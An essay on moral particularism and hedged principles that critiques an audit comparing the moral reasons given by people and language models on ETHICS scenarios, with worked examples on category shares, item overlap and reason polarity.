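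Hedged principles also include an account of what makes an exception permissible. According to Väyrynen's *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* (2009), people can grasp such a principle without knowing any particular list of exceptions. For example, someone might hold that lying is wrong because we need to rely on each other's word, and that a lie is permissible when it doesn't damage this reliance. Bluffing at poker would then be an exception, even if nobody had thought about poker. The auditor can apply this criterion to new cases, though people may disagree about whether a given lie damages trust.

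A principle that has exceptions can also be read without an "unless" clause. Knoks (2021), in *Moral Principles*, compares hedged principles, which have such clauses, with contributory ones, on which a promise always counts in favour of keeping it but can be outweighed. If someone breaks a promise in order to save a drowning child, both readings give the same verdict. The case is an exception to "promises ought to be kept" on the hedged reading, whereas on the contributory reading the promise still counts but is outweighed, as Leila's was by her father's illness.

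Sentences like "lying is wrong" look like generics, which are generalisations without a word such as "all" or "most". Ravi Thakral takes this grammar literally and argues that moral principles are generics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "mosquitos have wings" and "mosquitos carry West Nile virus" as examples of generics. Both are true, although nearly all mosquitos have wings and few carry the virus. On Thakral's model, "pleasure is good" might have far fewer exceptions than "stealing is wrong", and a principle against torturing babies for fun might have none, like the rule that bishops move diagonally in chess.

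If Thakral is right, an auditor can't catch a model in a contradiction by getting it to agree that lying is wrong and then finding a lie that it approves of. The generic claim that lying is wrong doesn't by itself settle how many exceptions to expect, or which ones. The auditor would have to find that out separately for lying, stealing and pleasure, and until then can only check the model's judgments case by case.

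### Reasons that are too weak to mention

On most of these accounts, some reasons disappear completely in the wrong context. Schroeder, in *holism, weight, and undercutting*, suspects that many of these reasons only become very weak. Suppose you see Tom Grabit leave a library, pull a book from under his shirt, cackle and run off. You have a good reason to believe that Tom stole a book. Many philosophers would say that if you then learn that Tom has an identical twin, Tim, what you saw is no longer a reason to believe it was Tom.

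Suppose there is a third identical sibling, Tam. Concluding that Tom did it would then be an even worse mistake than it was with two siblings. Learning about Tam weakens your reason further, so learning about Tim can't have reduced it to nothing. Schroeder concludes that people sometimes call a consideration "no reason" when it is just too weak a reason to be worth mentioning. In the board game Diplomacy, for instance, where players routinely deceive each other, "that it's a lie is no reason not to say it" may mean only that its being a lie is too weak a reason to bother with.

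Schroeder argues that claims about reasons seem to depend on everything else in a case because they are general claims. "All swans are white" is a general claim, and a black swan anywhere would make it false, however many white ones we have seen. Similarly, when someone calls a consideration a reason, they usually imply that it is fairly weighty, and so that nothing else in the situation weakens it much. Schroeder therefore thinks particularists are wrong to infer from this sensitivity to context that reasons defy generalisation.

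On this view, the lie in a Diplomacy case may still count slightly against the act in a model's judgment, even if the model never mentions it. An auditor could keep the rule that lies always count against an act, and treat all the variation as differences in how much they count. This explanation works well for reasons that seem to vanish, but less well for reasons that seem to reverse, such as Tyler's pleasure in torturing the cat.

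### Defaults that remove other defaults

The philosopher and logician John Horty has turned talk of defaults into a formal logic, set out in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). The logic has three ingredients: the facts of the case, a set of defaults, and a ranking of the defaults by priority. A default is a rule of the form "if this fact holds, conclude that", which a person may set aside in some cases. Leila and Omar, who had both promised to help someone move house, need only three:

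- D1: if you promised to help, go and help.
- D2: if your father is seriously ill, stay with him.
- D3: if someone got the promise out of you with a threat, ignore D1.

D2 has a higher priority than D1. D3 is an exclusion because it removes another default from consideration and doesn't itself favour any action.

1. Leila promised freely and her father is ill, so the facts trigger D1 and D2. She can't follow both. D2 ranks higher and defeats D1, so she stays.
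2. If her father recovers, only D1 applies, and she goes.
3. Omar made his promise under threat, which triggers D3. D3 removes D1 before it can compete with anything. D2 then has no rival, so he stays.
4. If Omar's father recovers, D2 no longer applies and D1 is still out of play. No default favours going.

These are the same conclusions we reached earlier, this time without using numbers. The logic also allows exclusions of exclusions. Suppose we add D4: if the threat was obviously a joke, ignore D3. D1 then applies again, and Omar has a reason to help. Schroeder describes the same pattern in reasons for belief. If the twins' mother says that Tim is in Thailand this week, your reason to suspect Tom regains its strength, but if she is a notorious liar, that reason weakens again.

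Horty has also proposed that a reason stops being a reason when its weight falls below a threshold. Schroeder prefers to say that the reason has become too weak to be relevant, partly because this explains where the threshold comes from and why it might vary between conversations.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) builds on Horty's logic to constrain AI agents. In the GRACE architecture, one module uses explicit defaults to work out which types of action are permissible. The AI agent chooses among those, and a separate guard blocks anything else. The paper's main example is an imaginary therapy assistant with one default to protect private information and a higher-ranked one to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so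 the assistant protects it and does nothing. After an overseer objects, the system gains a third default, ranked above privacy, to report a foreseeable risk of harm.

In a second version of the example, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The duty to report still defeats privacy, but nobody has ranked it against the patient's wishes. The module therefore permits either course and leaves the decision to the AI agent's own judgment. An auditor could see all of this in the system, including the missing ranking. The auditor could then check a presumption and its listed exceptions, although the list doesn't settle the hardest case.

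Jahn and colleagues assume that reasons, such as harm, typically stay the same across contexts, and that new settings mostly add new ways of defeating them. Holists would dispute that, but they could still use Horty's logic, because exclusions like D3 can stop a fact from counting as a reason, and a separate default can make the same fact count for the other side. An ordinary language model has no written list of defaults, so an auditor would have to propose one and test whether the model's judgments fit it.

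### What different particularists leave to check

Particularists have become more tolerant of patterns over the years. Väyrynen distinguishes the claims that there are no true moral principles, that we have no good evidence for any, and that morality doesn't depend on there being any. The debate has moved towards the third claim, which is the weakest and the closest to Dancy's position in 2004. Someone who accepts it can still accept that morality has many regularities, and that a model's judgments do too. This kind of particularism is therefore compatible with almost everything an auditor might want to check across cases.

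Moral judgments can also follow a pattern even if good judges shouldn't consult principles. According to the shorter Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, particularists see principles as "at best crutches" for people who lack moral sensitivity. Fluent speakers often just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, without consulting the rules of grammar. A judge who never thinks about principles could follow a pattern in the same way, and an auditor could still state that pattern and test for it.

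Under principled particularism, an auditor can examine each justification but can't assume that the principle behind it will settle the next case. Dancy's default reasons and Lance and Little's privileged conditions let the auditor do more, because they indicate what to expect before the model answers.

Strahovnik describes a radical particularism that rejects even default reasons and allows no moral generalities, however weak. On this view, an auditor couldn't infer from a model's treatment of lying in 499 scenarios how lying ought to count in the next one. The auditor could still ask about the same scenario twice, since nearly all particularists accept that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. But if Little is right that the day of the week can matter morally, even moving the scenario from Tuesday to Wednesday might change the right answer. Someone would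 have to judge every scenario separately, and the model's agreement with that judgment on one scenario would be no evidence that it would agree on another.

Strahovnik finds radical particularism counterintuitive because it can't explain why morality seems orderly. Even if radical particularism were true, a model might treat lying as a reason against any act that involves it. A radical particularist could accept predictions based on this regularity and still regard the regularity as a fault in the model.

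## An audit that counted moral reasons and what it found

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon and colleagues gave people and language models the same 500 short moral scenarios and asked for a verdict and a reason on each. For 300 of them, these judges also sorted their own reasons into categories on a form. The three strongest models matched the people's majority verdict almost nine times out of ten but often chose different reasons. Machidon and colleagues conclude that a good score on verdicts can be "misleadingly reassuring". How far their figures support this depends on what the judges could put on the form and how often people choose the same reasons as each other.

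### The scenarios and the judges

The scenarios come from ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). Online workers wrote most of the examples. Machidon and colleagues took 100 items from each of the dataset's five domains. In the commonsense items, someone describes what they did, and the judge says whether it was wrong. The deontology items, which concern duties, pair a request with an excuse. The justice items are claims about what somebody deserves or may expect. For utilitarianism, the judge picks the better of two options, and for virtue, says whether a character showed a certain trait.

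The excuses are the most interesting items for the debate about holism. In one example from ETHICS, someone asks, "Could you walk my dog now?" It may well be an excuse that the dog is sick or had a walk half an hour ago, but not that the neighbours don't walk their dog.

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut examples, so they had other workers judge each one again and threw out those with low agreement. They treat "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might break in to save someone. Machidon and colleagues likewise told their judges to assume ordinary circumstances and not to add facts. Holists' best examples often depend on unusual circumstances, such as a drug that swaps colours or a promise made under threat, so an audit of ordinary cases will contain few of them.

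Machidon and colleagues kept the original wording of the items. They looked for short, clear ones whose answer seemed to depend on something moral, and not just on plain facts or a telltale word. Three people from a pool of five judged each item. The models were three that the paper calls frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) and four open models (Gemma 12B, Gemma 27B and two GaMS models, which are versions of Gemma for Slovene). The models got task instructions similar to those given to the people and chose from the same options.

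### What the judges could tick

In the commonsense domain, a judge ticked principles only if it called an act wrong, choosing one or more of ten: harm, veracity, promissory fidelity, justice, reparation, beneficence, gratitude, self-improvement, freedom and respectfulness.

So each tick in this domain marks a reason why an act was wrong, and the totals don't mix reasons for an act with reasons against it. But the form can't record reasons in favour of an act, or objections that something else outweighed. Suppose two judges both think it permissible to lie to a murderer about where the victim is hiding. One thinks the dishonesty still counts against lying but matters far less than the victim's life. The other thinks a murderer has no claim to the truth, so the dishonesty doesn't count against lying at all. Neither would tick anything, so the form wouldn't distinguish an outweighed reason,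 like Leila's promise, from a disabled one, like Omar's.

Judges first marked each excuse as reasonable or not, then chose one "main status": impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. Those who saw a moral issue could also tick any of the ten principles. For justice, judges chose one reason (deserved, not deserved, partial or not partial) or wrote a short explanation. They explained their utilitarianism and virtue verdicts in free text, which Machidon and colleagues left out of the counts.

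The status options are much closer to what holists care about than the ten principles are. "Impossible to fulfil" corresponds to one of Dancy's enablers, the ability to do what one promised. "Irrelevant" means that the excuse has no bearing on the duty in this case, which can't be determined from the type of excuse alone. For example, "I've already walked him" is a good excuse if the walk was half an hour ago and a poor one if it was yesterday.

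However, the status field has no option for an excuse that has some force but not enough. "I'm tired" is a weak reason not to walk the dog, but a judge who rejects it has to call it either irrelevant, which is too strong, or morally wrong, which seems harsh. The field can therefore blur the same difference.

### Ross's duties as audit categories

Machidon and colleagues adapted the ten principles from the philosopher Robert Audi, who built on Ross's prima facie duties. In *Humanity as Common Ground*, Audi counts eight duties on Ross's list. He adds liberty and respectfulness.

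The philosopher Vojko Strahovnik, one of the audit's co-authors, had written about this list long before, in *Globalization, Globalized Ethics and Moral Theory*. That work explains each principle in a sentence (veracity, for instance, is "We should not lie") and adds that a prima facie duty "always offers a good moral reason, but not a conclusive one". In the terms used earlier, this is constant polarity. According to Strahovnik's Slovenian survey of particularism, Audi accepts that our overall duty depends on the whole situation, but not that a basic reason can switch from favoring an act to opposing it. If a trivial promise seems to stop counting when lives are at stake, Audi would say that it still counts but is no longer worth deliberating about.

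The audit's categories therefore come from a theory that Dancy rejects. Strahovnik would have known this, having also written the introduction to *Challenging Moral Particularism*, a Routledge collection with chapters by both Audi and Dancy. But judges can use the categories without accepting the theory. A judge who ticks "veracity" for one lie claims only that lying counted against that act, which Dancy could accept.

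The overlap between principles poses a more practical difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross derived the duty not to lie from two others. A lie injures the person who hears it and breaks an implicit promise that speakers will say what they think. A judge who agreed with Ross could put the same lie under harm, promissory fidelity, veracity, or all three.

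Respectfulness overlaps with even more. Audi calls it a duty of manner, meaning it concerns how we do something. For example, a manager can deliver the same performance report sympathetically or dryly. Since people can do almost any wrong thing disrespectfully, a judge could add respectfulness to almost any other tick. Harm is broad too, since Strahovnik counts embarrassing people and hurting their feelings as injuries. If someone mocks a colleague in front of the whole office, one judge might tick harm and another respectfulness for the same act.

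### From ticks to shares

Machidon and colleagues compare groups of judges by category share. For a group G, a domain p and a reason category r, the share is the number of times the group chose r, divided by the number of times it chose any category in that field:

P_G(r | p) = count_G(r, p) / Σ count_G(r′, p)

The sum runs over all categories r′ in the field. If people made 200 ticks in total and 50 were for veracity, veracity's share would be 25%.

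Deviation measures how far a group's shares are from the human ones. To calculate it, we take the difference between the two shares for each category, ignore whether it is positive or negative, and average the results:

Deviation(G, p) = (1 / |R_p|) × Σ |P_G(r | p) − P_H(r | p)|

H stands for the human annotators and |R_p| for the number of categories. Suppose people's shares for the four statuses were 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and a model's were 20%, 60%, 10% and 10%. The differences would be 20, 20, 0 and 0 percentage points, so the deviation would be their average, 10 points, or 0.10.

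Machidon and colleagues say that deviation "is not a moral error score". A model with a deviation of 0.10 might have better or worse reasons than the annotators. They describe the reasons as expressed grounds, meaning the reasons a judge gives, and don't claim that these reasons caused the verdicts.

### Similar verdicts

Claude matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88.9% of items, Gemini on 88.7% and ChatGPT on 88.3%. Gemma 27B reached 85.9%, and the other open models scored between 78.5% and 80.0%. The best models matched the majority about as often as the annotators agreed with one another, which was on 88.1% of verdicts. This comparison slightly favors the models, because a majority of three smooths out individual slips and oddities and is therefore easier to match than a single person.

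Agreement varied by domain. Each frontier model scored lowest on either justice or virtue, with scores from 82% to 88%, and two of the open models scored only 73% on justice. Gemma 12B matched the majority on 50.5% of the utilitarianism items, about the same as random guessing between two options.

### Different reasons

In the commonsense domain, harm was the most common principle in all three groups, with 41.3% of the annotators' mentions, 34.7% of the frontier models' and 37.7% of the open models'. Respectfulness made up 18.4% of the annotators' mentions and 25.7% of the frontier models'. The annotators chose promissory fidelity and veracity more often than the models did. Machidon and colleagues take this to mean that models often treat everyday wrongdoing as a breach of boundaries or politeness, while people more often distinguish trust, truthfulness and promise-keeping.

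Harm and respectfulness together made up 59.7% of the annotators' mentions and 60.4% of the frontier models'. The models' share was 7.3 points higher for respectfulness and 6.6 points lower for harm. If the models had mostly been ticking disrespect where people ticked broken promises and lies, the combined share should have risen by more. Much of the shift might instead come from cases like the mocked colleague, which fit either principle. The totals aren't enough to tell, because they don't show what the models ticked on the items where people ticked harm.

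The justice figures have a different problem because the reason comes close to repeating the verdict. Someone who thinks an expectation is reasonable will usually say that the person deserves it. Annotators chose "deserved" 52.0% of the time and "not deserved" 37.3%, while the frontier models chose them 44.0% and 46.0% of the time. In one item, a seller expects a customer to recommend him because he sold the customer a nice truck. All the annotators found this reasonable and chose "deserved", but the frontier models and both Gemma models found it unreasonable. Machidon and colleagues suggest that people accept reciprocity as a basis for desert, while many models apply a standard closer to formal entitlement. That may be right, but the annotators and models disagreed about the verdict, so the item isn't an example of agreement for different reasons.

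Annotators and models differed most on excuses. Annotators most often called an excuse irrelevant (37.9% of their choices), whereas both the frontier models (57.0%) and the open models (55.8%) most often chose "morally wrong". Differences in verdicts can't explain much of this, since the frontier models matched the majority on 88% to 94% of the deontology items.

The models also ticked different principles for excuses. Annotators chose promissory fidelity most often, at 26.9%, while the models chose it much less and relied more on harm, respectfulness and justice. This difference partly depends on the previous result, because judges ticked principles only when they saw a moral issue in the case. A person who called an excuse irrelevant would presumably tick none, while a model that called it morally wrong could tick several. The people's shares and the models' shares therefore describe partly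 different excuses, and promises could take a smaller share of the models' ticks even if the models cited promises as often as people did.

Models that agree equally well with people's verdicts can differ in how far their reasons deviate. Claude's deviation was low and Gemini's was substantially higher, although their verdict scores were only 0.2 points apart. Gemma 12B had the lowest verdict score but a fairly low deviation, partly because its errors were mainly on utilitarianism, where nobody counted reasons.

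### The stolen car at the toll booth

In one deontology item, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth says no, "because I stole this car." All three annotators rejected the excuse, and two of them marked it irrelevant. All the models rejected it too, but marked it morally wrong.

Machidon and colleagues think the annotators kept to the question of whether the theft has any bearing on the duty to pay, while the models responded to the most striking moral fact in the story. They call the models' response "moral overreach" because the models identified a wrong but not how it related to the toll. If they are right, this is the kind of mistake a holist would worry about. Theft is a serious matter in most contexts, but a judge who let it count everywhere would be treating it as a reason where it isn't one.

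But both answers fit the case, because the theft is irrelevant to the toll and also morally wrong. "Irrelevant" describes how the excuse relates to the duty to pay, while "morally wrong" could describe the theft, the refusal to pay or everything the driver did. Each judge could choose only one status, so its answer couldn't include both. The models' verdicts suggest agreement with the annotators about the toll, since all of them were that stealing the car doesn't excuse anyone from paying it.

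The models' choice seems odder in another item, where someone who is supposed to walk the dog soon refuses because he walked it yesterday. All the annotators rejected the excuse as irrelevant. Several models rejected it as morally wrong, and one of the GaMS models accepted it. Unlike the item about the stolen car, this one has no theft that could explain the choice. The label may refer to leaving the dog without a walk, which would follow naturally enough from rejecting the excuse, but "morally wrong" is a strong phrase for a late walk.

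Asking the models two separate questions would help to decide between these readings. The first is whether the theft makes any difference to whether the driver should pay, and the second is whether the driver did anything wrong. If the models answered no to the first and yes to the second, their answers would relate the excuse to the duty correctly and would differ from the annotators' only in which fact came first. That difference could still matter to someone who wanted advice about the toll and was lectured about the car instead. A yes to the first question would give Machidon and colleagues much better evidence of overreach.

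### How often people chose the same reasons

Machidon and colleagues also measured item-level overlap, which is how far two judges chose the same reasons for the same scenario. Where judges could tick several principles, the measure was Jaccard overlap, the number of principles both judges ticked divided by the number at least one ticked. If one judge ticks harm and veracity and another ticks harm and respectfulness, they share one principle out of three, an overlap of about 0.33. For fields with a single choice, the figure is the proportion of pairs that chose the same option.

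| Field | Between annotators | Between frontier models | Between open models | Between annotators and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense principles | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
| Deontology principles | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
| Main status of an excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Justice reason | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

Machidon and colleagues stress that people and models overlap much less (0.350 for commonsense principles) than frontier models do with one another (0.687). But the annotators overlapped with one another at only 0.420. Judged against the overlap among frontier models, even a typical annotator would seem to have strangely different moral grounds from the other annotators.

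Machidon and colleagues find the strongest divergence in the deontology principles, where people and models had their lowest overlap, 0.235. The annotators also overlapped least with one another there, at 0.265. The gap between these figures, 0.030, is the smallest of the four, and with five annotators it could easily depend on who took part. The researchers acknowledge that low overlap needn't be a failure, because a harmful act may also be disrespectful, dishonest or a breach of trust. That also applies when one of the judges is a model.

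So the principles give only weak evidence that a model's reasons for a given verdict differ more from a person's than another person's would. There is stronger evidence that people and models have different tendencies, because their shares for "irrelevant" and "morally wrong" were not close. If both groups had varied around the same average, most of the individual differences should have cancelled out over 100 excuses, leaving the groups with similar shares.

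Even so, the human average comes from only five people, who share a broadly Central European background. If they divided the work evenly, each supplied a fifth of the human answers, so one person who used the word "irrelevant" unusually often could have noticeably raised its share. Machidon and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators aren't culturally representative and that other prompts or model versions might change the numbers. They also selected the items by hand, so the selection may reflect their own sense of what counts as a moral question.

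The gap between people and models is widest for the main status of an excuse. Two annotators chose the same status 63.2% of the time, while an annotator and a model did so 53.7% of the time. But this is also the field where a judge might have to choose between two correct answers.

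## What equal and unequal category shares imply

Machidon and colleagues infer from differences in category shares that people and models have different moral grounds. This comparison requires much weaker assumptions than a holist might suspect. We can add up mentions of promises over 100 cases without assuming that a promise that counts in one case also counts in the others. A difference in shares can therefore be informative even if reasons change from case to case as much as Dancy thinks, though it shows less than auditors usually want, and equal shares show very little.

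### What follows from a gap

Suppose people and models fill in the same form about the same cases. Let n_G(i, r) be the average number of times a judge in group G ticks category r for case i. If three people judge a case and two of them tick "harm", the average is 2/3. As long as each case has the same number of judges from the group, we can write the category share in terms of these averages:

P_G(r) = Σ_i n_G(i, r) / Σ_i Σ_r′ n_G(i, r′)

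If people and models choose the same categories at the same rates in every case, then n is the same for both groups for every i and r. The numerators and denominators therefore match, and the shares are equal. So if the shares differ, the two groups chose differently in at least one case.

This argument puts no limit on how n varies between cases. Both groups might cite a remark's humour at dinner and ignore it when someone is looking for the fire exit. If both vary in the same way, their totals still match. Context-dependence alone therefore can't make the totals differ, and a holist can accept the finding that people and models chose differently in at least one case.

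"Somewhere" is vague, but when each judge picks exactly one category per case we can say how often they must have disagreed:

disagreement ≥ ½ × Σ_r |P_G(r) − P_H(r)|

The differences between two judges' category shares give a minimum for how often they disagree, but not a maximum. Each disagreement moves one choice from one category to another, so it can change the sum of the differences by at most two choices. In the earlier example with four statuses, the shares differed by 20, 20, 0 and 0 points, a total of 40, so the judges must have disagreed on at least 20 cases in 100 and could have disagreed on all 100.

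The justice reasons in the audit show how far disagreement can exceed the minimum. "Not deserved" had a share 8.7 points higher among the frontier models than among the annotators, so an annotator and a frontier model must have chosen different reasons at least 8.7% of the time on average. If both had ignored the cases and picked reasons at random in proportion to their shares, they would have disagreed about 60% of the time. The actual disagreement rate, with the open models included, was 35.2%, which could not have been calculated from the shares alone.

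The points above concern the ticks that judges actually made. Two groups with identical habits may still tick differently by chance, especially with three judges per case, so an auditor who wants to claim a lasting difference between the groups also has to show that chance is an unlikely explanation.

### When only wrong acts get a reason

The audit's commonsense form collected principles only for acts that a judge had called wrong, so a disagreement about verdicts could look like a disagreement about reasons.

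In a constructed example, an audit has 100 acts: 25 lies, 25 injuries and 50 that nobody objects to. People call all the lies and injuries wrong, and tick "veracity" for each lie and "harm" for each injury. The model does the same, except that it classes eight of the lies as harmless white lies and doesn't call them wrong. It agrees with people's verdicts on 92 of the 100 acts, which is typical of the frontier models, which scored between 91% and 94% in this domain. Veracity makes up 25 of the people's 50 ticks, or 50%, but only 17 of the model's 42, or about 40%. The gap is nearly 10 points, although the model and the people give the same reason every time they both call an act wrong.

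That is larger than the 7.3 points by which the frontier models exceeded the annotators on respectfulness. I don't conclude that verdicts explain the real gap, because the example depends on all eight disagreements being about lies. Disagreements spread evenly over different kinds of wrong would barely change the shares.

To check whether a gap in category shares reflects different reasons, an auditor can recalculate the shares using only the acts that both people and models called wrong. Any gap that remains is then a difference in reasons. But this excludes the acts people and models disagree about, where their reasons may differ most.

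Something similar can happen without a form, because judges explain themselves more often in some cases than in others. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, used Claude models to extract the values that Claude expressed in 308,210 real conversations. Claude stated its values more explicitly when it resisted or redirected what a user wanted, and those values were often ethical ones such as harm prevention. It strongly resisted users in 3.0% of conversations. A tally of explicitly stated reasons would therefore draw disproportionately on a small and unusual set of cases.

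### Different mixes of cases

The derivation also assumes that both groups judge the same cases. A hypothetical judge who cites harm in every medical case and a promise in every family case would have a harm share of 80% on a set of 80 medical and 20 family cases, but 20% on a set of 20 medical and 80 family cases. If an auditor gave the first set to a model and the second to people, their harm shares could differ by 60 points even if both would cite the same reason in any given case.

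Context-dependence causes trouble when someone compares category shares from different sets of cases. A judge who cited harm equally often in medical and family cases would have the same harm share on either set. Anyone who makes this comparison therefore assumes that each reason comes up at a stable rate, which is the closest a comparison of shares comes to assuming context invariance.

How often Claude expresses a given value varies by task. Huang and colleagues found that "healthy boundaries" was strongly associated with relationship advice and "historical accuracy" with controversial historical events. They measured how much each value's frequency varied across tasks by dividing its standard deviation by its average. Even the steadiest value, transparency, scored 1.23, so its standard deviation was larger than its average. They call the steadier values "context-invariant", which means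 only that these values come up at relatively similar rates in different tasks. A value could come up equally often in every task and still count for an act in one task and against it in another.

Demographers have a standard way of dealing with different mixes, since a town with many old people will have a high death rate even if it is a healthy place to live. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out the method that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. For an audit in which each case gets one reason, it splits a gap in harm shares into two sums over the kinds of case, k:

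- the mix: Σ_k (average harm rate in k) × (difference in k's share of the cases)
- the judges: Σ_k (average share of k among the cases) × (difference in harm rate in k)

In another constructed example, people get 20 medical and 80 family cases, and cite harm in all the medical cases and none of the family cases. The model gets 80 medical and 20 family cases, and cites harm in all the medical cases and half of the family cases. The harm shares are 20% for people and 90% for the model, a gap of 70 points. The difference in case mix contributes 1 × 0.6 for medical cases and 0.25 × (−0.6) for family cases, or 45 points in total. The difference in how often the judges cite harm within each category contributes nothing for medical cases and 0.5 × 0.5 for family cases, or 25 points. Most of the gap therefore comes from the choice of cases.

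Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method requires only the rates and proportions, not the individual records. Readers could therefore apply it to a published audit if the auditors broke down their totals by kind of case. If judges give several reasons per case, each kind of case must be weighted by its share of the reasons, not its share of the cases.

Machidon and colleagues avoided most of this problem by giving everyone the same scenarios. Russo and colleagues did too, and they asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had commented on it, so that popular dilemmas would not count for more in the human data than in the models'. The mix could still differ slightly if, for instance, the models named more values per answer on family dilemmas than on others, because family dilemmas would then supply a larger share of all the values the models named.

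### Equal shares and opposite reasons

Equal category shares don't imply that people and a model give the same reasons, even when both judge the same cases and always give a reason. In a hypothetical audit of 100 cases, people cite promises in the first 50 and harm in the other 50, while the model does the reverse. Each category has a 50% share for both people and the model, so the deviation is 0, the best possible score. Item-level overlap is also 0, the worst possible score, because the model never gives the reason that people give. A model that chose between the two reasons at random would have an expected overlap of 0.5.

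A perfect swap like this is unlikely, but differences often partly cancel out when researchers compare totals. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) describes a classifier that correctly counts 1,000 positive items even though it misclassifies some items, because it makes as many false positives as false negatives. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), on using language models in place of survey respondents, points out that a model could reproduce every answer in a population and still assign the answers to the wrong people.

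*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) found a mismatch of this kind in experiments where people choose between profiles that differ in several attributes, such as skill and country of origin. The models came fairly close to people's overall preference for each attribute, but they didn't reliably reproduce the combinations people chose or the choices of individuals. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) adjusted models' survey answers to match people's totals on each question. The simulated respondents then covered the range of real respondents better than before, but not as well as a second sample of real people did.

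These studies are about survey answers and choices, not moral reasons, but totals can't show the same kinds of mismatch in an audit of reasons either. A low deviation like Claude's is therefore only weak evidence that a model gives the same reasons as people in the same cases. Item-level overlap is much better evidence if the auditor compares it with the overlap that random choices at the same rates would produce.

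### Reasons for and reasons against

Item-level overlap can also miss disagreement, because two judges can mention the same consideration and count it on opposite sides. In a hypothetical audit of 100 cases, both people and the model mention pleasure every time. People count it against the act in 40 cases, all of which resemble Tyler's torture of the cat, and in favour in the other 60. The model always counts it in favour. If "pleasure" is a single category, the shares are equal and item-level overlap is perfect.

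The remedy is to split the category into "pleasure, in favour" and "pleasure, against" and calculate a signed share for each. People's signed shares are then 60% and 40%, the model's are 100% and 0%, and the deviation rises from 0 to 0.40. Signed shares can still match when the model and people disagree on individual cases, for example if the model counted pleasure against the act in 40 cases, but not the same 40 as people. The auditor should therefore also calculate item-level overlap with the signed categories.

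Researchers already have tools for recording polarity. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to list the values, rights and duties that bear on an act and label each as supporting the act, opposing it, or possibly either. The training data came from GPT-4, and all three human annotators accepted 87% of the labels in a sample of it. In the published examples, safety opposes driving at the road's maximum speed but supports honking ten times at a driver who cuts in.

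An atomist can accept that example, although it looks like a reversal of polarity. Speeding endangers people, while honking may warn them. Even if "it endangers people" always counts against an act and "it protects people" always counts in favour, a category called "safety" will contain reasons on both sides. So will "harm" if it covers both causing harm and preventing it. An auditor who counts values without recording whether each one counts for or against the act can therefore lose information even if holism is false.

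Russo and colleagues used Value Kaleidoscope to identify the values in the rationales they studied, but adapted it to output only the values. Their finding that autonomy makes up a much larger share of the models' mentions than of people's therefore does not show whether autonomy counted for or against what the person in the dilemma did. The tool's existing labels might not have settled this, because they were designed to classify how a value bears on an act, and the auditor needs to know how a particular commenter thought it did.

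Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, came closer to what an auditor needs by comparing the values that models say they would encourage in a situation with the values in the advice they then write. A language model detects which of ten basic values appear in a text, then scores each one as +1 if the text encourages it, −1 if it discourages it, and 0 if it is neutral. Two people applying the scheme by hand agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 on the full set of labels (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The automated version agreed less closely with human annotations, with a kappa of about 0.62.

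One measure used by Rakshit and colleagues takes the difference between the two scores for each value in each scenario, then averages the differences. Deviation adds up the mentions over all the cases before comparing the groups, so opposite differences can cancel out. For the pleasure example, Rakshit and colleagues' measure would be 0.40, and it would stay above zero even if the model had reversed pleasure in 40 different cases. But this measure treats a value that is absent from a text as neutral, so it can fail to distinguish a judge who never noticed a promise from one who noticed it and decided that a threat had disabled it.

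### A form that asks only what made an act wrong

The commonsense form also fixes the polarity in advance, since every tick counts against the act.

Suppose the constructed judges of pleasure use such a form, with pleasure added to its categories. People and the model both call the 40 cruel acts wrong and tick "harm" for each, and neither objects to the other 60 acts. People also tick "pleasure" for the cruel acts. The model doesn't, because it treats the pleasure as counting in favour of them, though not by enough to make them right. Pleasure makes up 50% of people's ticks and 0% of the model's. These shares reveal a disagreement, but they make it look as if the model overlooked pleasure, when it took pleasure into account in all 100 cases.

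A judge can fill in the form even if reasons change polarity between cases. If a consideration counts against one act and in favour of another, the judge ticks it for the first and leaves it blank for the second. But an auditor may take a low total to mean that the judge cares little about the consideration. That inference presupposes that the consideration would have counted against the act in the cases where the judge left it blank.

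### Longer lists of reasons

Category shares have to add up to 100%, so a judge can lower the share of one reason by mentioning others. In a hypothetical audit of 100 broken promises, people tick only "promise" every time, while the model always ticks "promise", "harm" and "respect". "Promise" then has a 100% share among people's reasons and a 33% share among the model's, although both cited it in every case. Item-level overlap also falls to 0.33, because people and the model share one of the three categories ticked.

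Biologists face this problem when they sequence the DNA of bacteria. Gloor, Macklaim and colleagues (2017), in *Microbiome Datasets Are Compositional*, explain it with tigers and ladybugs. If a few ladybugs fly into a forest, the number of tigers stays the same. But a sequencing machine has a limited number of slots, so extra ladybugs would displace tigers in its results. Gloor and colleagues recommend comparing ratios instead. If people cite promises in 60 cases and honesty in 30, and a model does the same but adds respect in 90, the promise share drops from 67% to 33%, while the ratio of promises to honesty stays at two to one. Ratios that involve respect are harder to handle, because people never cited it and division by zero is undefined.

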